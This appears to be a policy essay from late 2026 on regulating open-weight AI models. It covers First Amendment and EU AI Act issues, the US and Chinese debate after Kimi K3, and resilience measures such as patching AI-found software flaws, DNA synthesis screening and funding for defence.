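In the United States, a restriction on publishing weights must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the code or a paper describing it. According to Lawfare, a district court ruled that both were speech and that the export restriction was unconstitutional.

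Programmers can read source code that others have written, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way, since they are billions of numbers produced by training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It nevertheless classifies a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, in which officials block publication in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

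In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go promptly to court, and prove that the film was not protected speech.

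Vagle's advice seems right even if weights turn out not to be speech. A deadline and review by a judge would also have helped in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's hosted models. Officials would find the burden of proof harder to meet for open weights, because they would have to show a danger before anyone had used the model. They would therefore need good test results for legal as well as technical reasons.

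### The EU's exemption

The EU AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open general-purpose models. Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act drops both duties if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

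The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model of K3's design would cross that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, assuming the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. Meta used roughly that many tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. K3 might not qualify for the exemption even below the threshold, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The European Commission's guidelines don't count a licence with that sort of condition as free and open source.

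This division is sensible because it spares small developers and keeps the testing duties for the models most likely to be dangerous. However, it is hard to enforce after a model is published. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but a Chinese developer with no European business has little to lose by refusing, and copies already downloaded would remain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) judged in *Beyond the Binary* that governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of weights that nobody can recall.

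### The argument after Kimi K3

Moonshot's announcement of K3 in July 2026 prompted reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24 more than 230 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and Hugging Face, which profit when people run open models, but also OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website.

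Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter. He did not ask for a ban, but he wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides disagree mostly about how open models affect safety.

| Question | The letter | Amodei | What the evidence supports |
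|---|---|---|---|
| Do open models help defenders? | Yes, by spreading defensive tools | They may help attackers more, especially in biology | Neither claim in general |
| Does openness make models safer? | Yes, because outsiders can find and fix problems | Not necessarily | The finding more than the fixing |
| Do open models reduce concentration? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses | Yes, on price and choice |
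| Can a developer undo a release? | No | No | No |

The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. In cybersecurity, the best defensive models of 2026 were closed, and defenders got them through trusted-access schemes. Open models matter more to the small firms and foreign teams that these schemes leave out. Attackers also use open models, as the NCSC reported in November, and nobody has measured which side gains more from them.

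Amodei gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to build. Defences do take longer, since vaccines need trials and factories. Whether a model can give that much help is still uncertain. The one large laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models, found no clear effect on whether novices finished the work.

The letter's argument about transparency is sound for research. The government institutes that tested GLM-5.2 could study it without its developer's permission, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered models so that others could examine them. But finding a flaw in an open model doesn't repair the copies people already have. Published weights also don't show how the developer assessed the risks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that developers may have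 little incentive to disclose this.

The evidence for open-weight models is strongest on reducing market concentration. Moonshot charged much less for K3 than Anthropic did for Fable, and when Fable went offline in June, customers who ran open-weight models themselves were unaffected. The benefit is limited because few organisations can train the next model themselves.

Both sides accept that a release is irreversible, but they draw different conclusions. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That suits hosted models better than open ones, because by the time an open model's harms are demonstrated, it may be too late to prevent more. Amodei's testing proposal suits open models better, provided the tests are good enough and cover only the most capable models. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means persuading the Chinese government.

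### China's undecided policy

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. On July 17, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers thought this settled the question, but Xi's next point in the speech was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable.

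The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so it presumably found their risks acceptable. Open releases also bring Chinese companies attention, investors and cloud customers while a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve everyone themselves.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because Chinese networks already identify and monitor their users closely. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. If that is right, the risk of a Chinese clampdown will rise as open models approach the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the NCSC expects to happen during 2027.

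*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) relays reports that Beijing is considering export controls on Chinese companies' most advanced weights. Such a clampdown would keep restrictions on American models effective for longer, because the most likely source of an open equivalent would be gone. It would also hurt the many countries that build on Chinese weights. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank CNAS, treats the loss of access to open weights as a question of AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on.

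Downloaded weights give a country more control than a foreign API does, since the supplier can't switch them off. But Sharma argues that adopters come to depend on the next release, and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. For now the dependence is limited, because a ministry can switch to another model fairly quickly. Some projects in Southeast Asia mix American and Chinese models to keep it limited.

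Shutting down open-weight development in the United States would not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models, according to Just Security. That is probably true of a blanket ban on publishing weights, but a test that delayed only the most capable releases by a few weeks would have a much smaller effect.

### What Washington had done by December

By September 2026, Congress had restricted Chinese open models only through government purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma thinks a ban on downloads may not be lawful.

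In the summer, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The administration's main formal step that autumn was the November chip rule, which put no limits on publishing model weights.

At the start of December, Americans could still publish and download open weights with no compulsory federal test, and industry was lobbying to keep it that way. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had cited lower AI costs as one of the benefits across the economy. Congress could preserve this access and still require tests of the few most capable models before release.

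## Wide access with stronger defences

Most limits on access delay attackers by months. Supporters of wide access would accept that capabilities spread, let people benefit from them, and put the government's effort into making attacks fail. Their case depends on how much people gain from access and whether defenders can prepare in time.

### What workers and small firms gain

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The agents' employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

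The results are less encouraging for running a small business, which is more varied work. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random subset of 640 business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The adviser had no clear effect on average business performance. Owners who were already doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems.

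The gains also looked small across a whole labour market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official pay records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%.

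The models in these studies are now at least two years old, so the results probably understate what current models can do. But the studies do suggest that people need more than access. A business owner who can't tell good advice from bad may gain little from a cheaper model. In 2026, the smallest US firms were still much less likely than large ones to use AI.

The studies also provide little evidence against a short delay. A bookkeeper who waits six months for a better model still has the old one, so she loses only the difference between the two. That difference may be large for a biologist or a security researcher, whose work depends on the newest capabilities. Under a permanent restriction, everyone would lose more each year as the best models improved.

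### Which gains need open weights

The Kenyan owners needed only a phone and a messaging app to use the model, without downloading its weights. Many of the benefits of diffusion come from cheap hosted access like this, and a government could preserve those benefits while requiring tests before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights.

| Benefit | Is cheap hosted access enough? | What open weights add |
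|---|---|---|
| Help with writing, customer service and routine advice | Yes | Little |
| Lower prices | Partly, if several closed providers compete | Rival companies can host the same model |
| Work on data that can't leave an organisation's computers | Sometimes, under special contracts | The organisation can run the model itself |
| Protection against a sudden cut-off | No | A downloaded copy keeps working |
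| Research on how a model works | Only in part | Researchers can inspect and alter the weights |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | Yes, for defenders whom providers accept | An alternative for those whom providers reject |

Open models are only part of the reason access is cheap. Closed providers also compete with each other, as the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices shows.

### Concentration of power

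Limiting access lets a few companies and officials choose who gets the best tools, as they did in 2026 with Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Publishing a model's weights removes their power to choose who can use that model.

Wide access does much less to spread the ability to build the next model than the ability to use current ones. A ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers still depends on Moonshot or another developer for a successor. Wide access also doesn't give everyone equal use of a model, since a company that can afford to run a thousand copies all day has an advantage over a company that can afford to run one.

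Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, opposes "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping dangerous AI scarce, partly because it makes safety brittle. If a country relies on a handful of companies to keep capable models away from attackers, one theft or leak can defeat the policy and leave defenders who relied on scarcity unprepared.

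Enforcement could also threaten freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that governments can watch. AI has no such bottleneck once the weights are on somebody's laptop.

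The argument that restrictions concentrate power can't settle how much restriction is right, because preventing a mass-casualty attack also protects freedom. If a widely available model helped a small group kill thousands of people, the public might demand far more surveillance than any licensing scheme would have needed. The argument does count against restrictions that have no end date or outside review.

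### Resilience as a policy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what a government can do if it assumes a capability will spread. They trace harm through five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Limits on models act on the first two stages, and what the paper calls adaptation acts on the rest.

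Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to shut down a hospital's computers:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute the attackers.
- Defence makes the attempt fail, for instance because the hospital has already used AI to find and repair its flaws.
- Remedy limits the damage if the attack succeeds. The hospital might have backup power, a practised plan for restoring its systems, and compensation for its losses.

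Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they worked. They admit that adaptation can be slow even when the danger is widely known. Societies took decades to act against smoking after the evidence was clear.

Governments may not have decades to build defences against AI misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and a researcher at CSET, proposed that they prepare during the delay between a frontier capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Testers can infer from what the best model does what attackers will soon be able to do, so officials know which defences to build.

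Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. Governments can track the most advanced AI projects by watching for enormous clusters of chips, because the newest models always need them. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid, a government has to control every model above a certain level of skill, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. Its rules would have to cover a growing number of people and would become less effective.

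The strategy she was answering, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and safeguards would stop models from helping attackers. The argument for such a policy is that some people will certainly attempt an attack, society can't reliably stop them today, and one success could kill thousands or millions.

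Toner accepts all of this but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, because the controls would fail within a few years and leave the underlying weakness in place. She still supports some delay through targeted measures that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models closed for a while, and she wants better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier.

How defenders use the delay matters as much as its length. Suppose hospitals fix 5% of their remaining vulnerable systems each month. They will have fixed about 26% after a six-month delay and 46% after twelve months. If they instead fix 20% a month, they will have fixed 74% after six months. In this example, working four times as fast fixes many more systems than doubling the delay.

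Toner warns that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or critical systems prove too hard to overhaul. When she wrote, open models trailed closed ones by "months or years". In 2026, they trailed by about four to seven months in hacking ability, which is very little time to rebuild the security of a national water system. The best argument for the approach of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is that some defences can't be ready before open models catch up.

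Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). All three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. But they also think people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. If so, defences will tend to lag as well, unless governments can speed up the slow steps.

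### The backlog of software flaws

Cybersecurity is the best available test of resilience, because defenders got a head start with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and part of the record is public. That record shows that flaws are now easy to find but still difficult to repair.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by VulnCheck. By November 2, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of these, 217 (about 4%) were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers, and 193 had not yet been sent.

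That figure is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws, or 12% of those it had reported. Anthropic's higher count includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in a critical verdict.

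The trend is more informative than either total. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves Anthropic's figures from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. If the reports stopped and repairs continued at that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years. But many of the reports were new in November, so some fixes may already have been in progress.

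A large backlog of reported flaws doesn't necessarily mean a large danger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That could mean most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that reporting them early prevented attacks. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it excludes flaws that are still secret.

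### What slows repair

Much of the delay comes from checking whether a reported flaw is real and dangerous. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but its reviewers had been able to check only about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says assessing a report takes hours to days, and the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. In late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each took four hours to assess, a day's reports would fill the working day of five people.

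Models' security reports are much more accurate than they were a year or two ago, but models are still poor at distinguishing ordinary bugs from security flaws. Anthropic now offers free scans whose results go to maintainers without human review. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a first email listing 45 flaws, all but one rated low severity. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine.

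The scans suit teams that have time to deal with the results. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many are overwhelmed. Software maintained by one exhausted volunteer may therefore get the least help, even if thousands of companies depend on it.

Models can also write patches, with mixed results. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, automated systems found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software and patched 61%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a harder test on six complex flaws from real software. The two models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program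 behaved, and they often blocked one route but left another open. Newer models may do better, but someone who knows the code still has to check the patch.

Careful preparation seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, which checks each finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is describing his own project, which is far smaller than Anthropic's, but the result fits Stenberg's account of what takes time.

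Leaving a flaw unrepaired has become riskier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore cut the time it gives maintainers to fix flaws before it publishes them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

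Shorter deadlines push maintainers to act without giving them more time. To try to save time, the curl project has kept only high and critical vulnerability reports private since October 26 (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Outsiders can now help assess the rest, but attackers can read them too.

Governments could reduce delays in repairs by funding maintainers of widely used software and shared teams that check reported flaws before they reach volunteers. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in free model use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. A larger share of future funding should probably go to people who can assess and repair flaws.

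A patch also protects nobody until organisations install it. Most of the attacks the NCSC described in November used old weaknesses, so better defence partly means getting a hospital or small manufacturer to install updates that have been available for years.

### Defence against biological attacks

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can monitor an attacker who plans with a downloaded model. But the attacker still needs physical materials, and a government can put checks on those regardless of which model the attacker used.

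One of the most useful checks is on orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories can buy from companies that build it from chemicals. A careful company verifies the customer's identity and compares each order with a database of dangerous organisms. If an order matches part of a dangerous virus, staff investigate before shipping it.

This screening has had serious gaps. In a test reported in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT used simple techniques to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Assembling the fragments into a working virus would still take skill.

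AI can also help disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that they had used protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, on computers only. Some screening programs missed many of them. After updates by their developers, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. This is the process Toner has in mind, since researchers found the weakness before any known attacker used it and the companies had time to repair most of it.

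The law still leaves gaps in DNA screening. Toner points to the screening rules in the 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. The rules applied through federal research funding, so they didn't bind every buyer. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise them within 90 days, but the officials missed the deadline. A law requiring every seller to screen orders and check customers would close a larger gap, though it would also need to cover the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

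If prevention fails, early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people by then. Testing sewage and routinely sequencing samples from sick travellers could provide this warning, and neither requires knowing in advance which virus to look for.

Vaccines are slower. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna gave the first volunteer a trial dose on March 16, about nine weeks later. Regulators did not authorise a vaccine tested in large trials until December. AI might shorten vaccine design, but that was already the quick part. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a similar point about drugs and ask whether institutions could speed up testing. Faster testing would also help against natural epidemics.

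The claim that attack is faster than defence is therefore right about vaccines made for a particular virus, because an attacker can prepare in secret for a year, while vaccine developers start only after people fall ill. The claim is less convincing for defences that work against many viruses and can be ready beforehand, such as DNA screening, stockpiled masks and broad-spectrum antivirals. Preparing an attack also takes time, judging by how few novices finished the laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial.

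A broad defence can still fail, and one failure could cause a pandemic. Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. A delay is therefore more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity, which strengthens the case for leaving hazardous biological data out of open models.

### Paying for adoption and defence

Governments are spending heavily to get people to use AI. Their published figures mix grants, loans and private investment, so they are hard to compare.

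The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted adoption and encouraged open-weight models. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. A pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, has given hundreds of research projects access to computing and models. The share of US firms using AI has grown since then, but nobody has shown how much of the growth came from federal programmes.

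Support for defence has been less steady. Bernardi and colleagues cite the AI Cyber Challenge, which had $29.5 million in prizes, as an example of preparing before a capability spreads. But the cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That August, the health department also wound down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the technology that let Moderna start its trial within nine weeks.

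**European Union.** The Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directed about €1 billion towards AI adoption in industries such as healthcare and manufacturing. A larger plan, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to the statistics office Eurostat. Most of that rise came before Apply AI began, so the strategy can't have been the main cause.

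The EU has also set aside €36 million over three years for a Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies that help after major attacks. Among the EU's other security measures, the Cyber Resilience Act may do more, since it makes manufacturers responsible for fixing flaws in their products. Most of its duties start in December 2027.

**China.** The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027, and 90% by 2030. China had already set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or more than $8 billion. According to official figures, the number of people using generative AI roughly doubled in the six months to June 2025, reaching 515 million before the plan existed. The plan calls for stronger security but doesn't give a budget for it.

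These figures don't show exactly how much each government spends on defence, because spending on hospitals, police and ordinary computer security also counts. But they suggest that defence has not kept pace with adoption, especially in the United States. Bernardi and colleagues draw a comparison with climate policy, where the OECD estimated that 27% of finance went to adapting to climate change. The right share for AI could be higher or lower, but 27% of the EU's €1 billion would be €270 million, more than seven times the Cybersecurity Reserve.

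Governments could also combine the two kinds of spending. A small firm that receives public money to adopt AI could use part of it to install updates, set up backups and replace weak passwords. The firm can start this work without access to Mythos.
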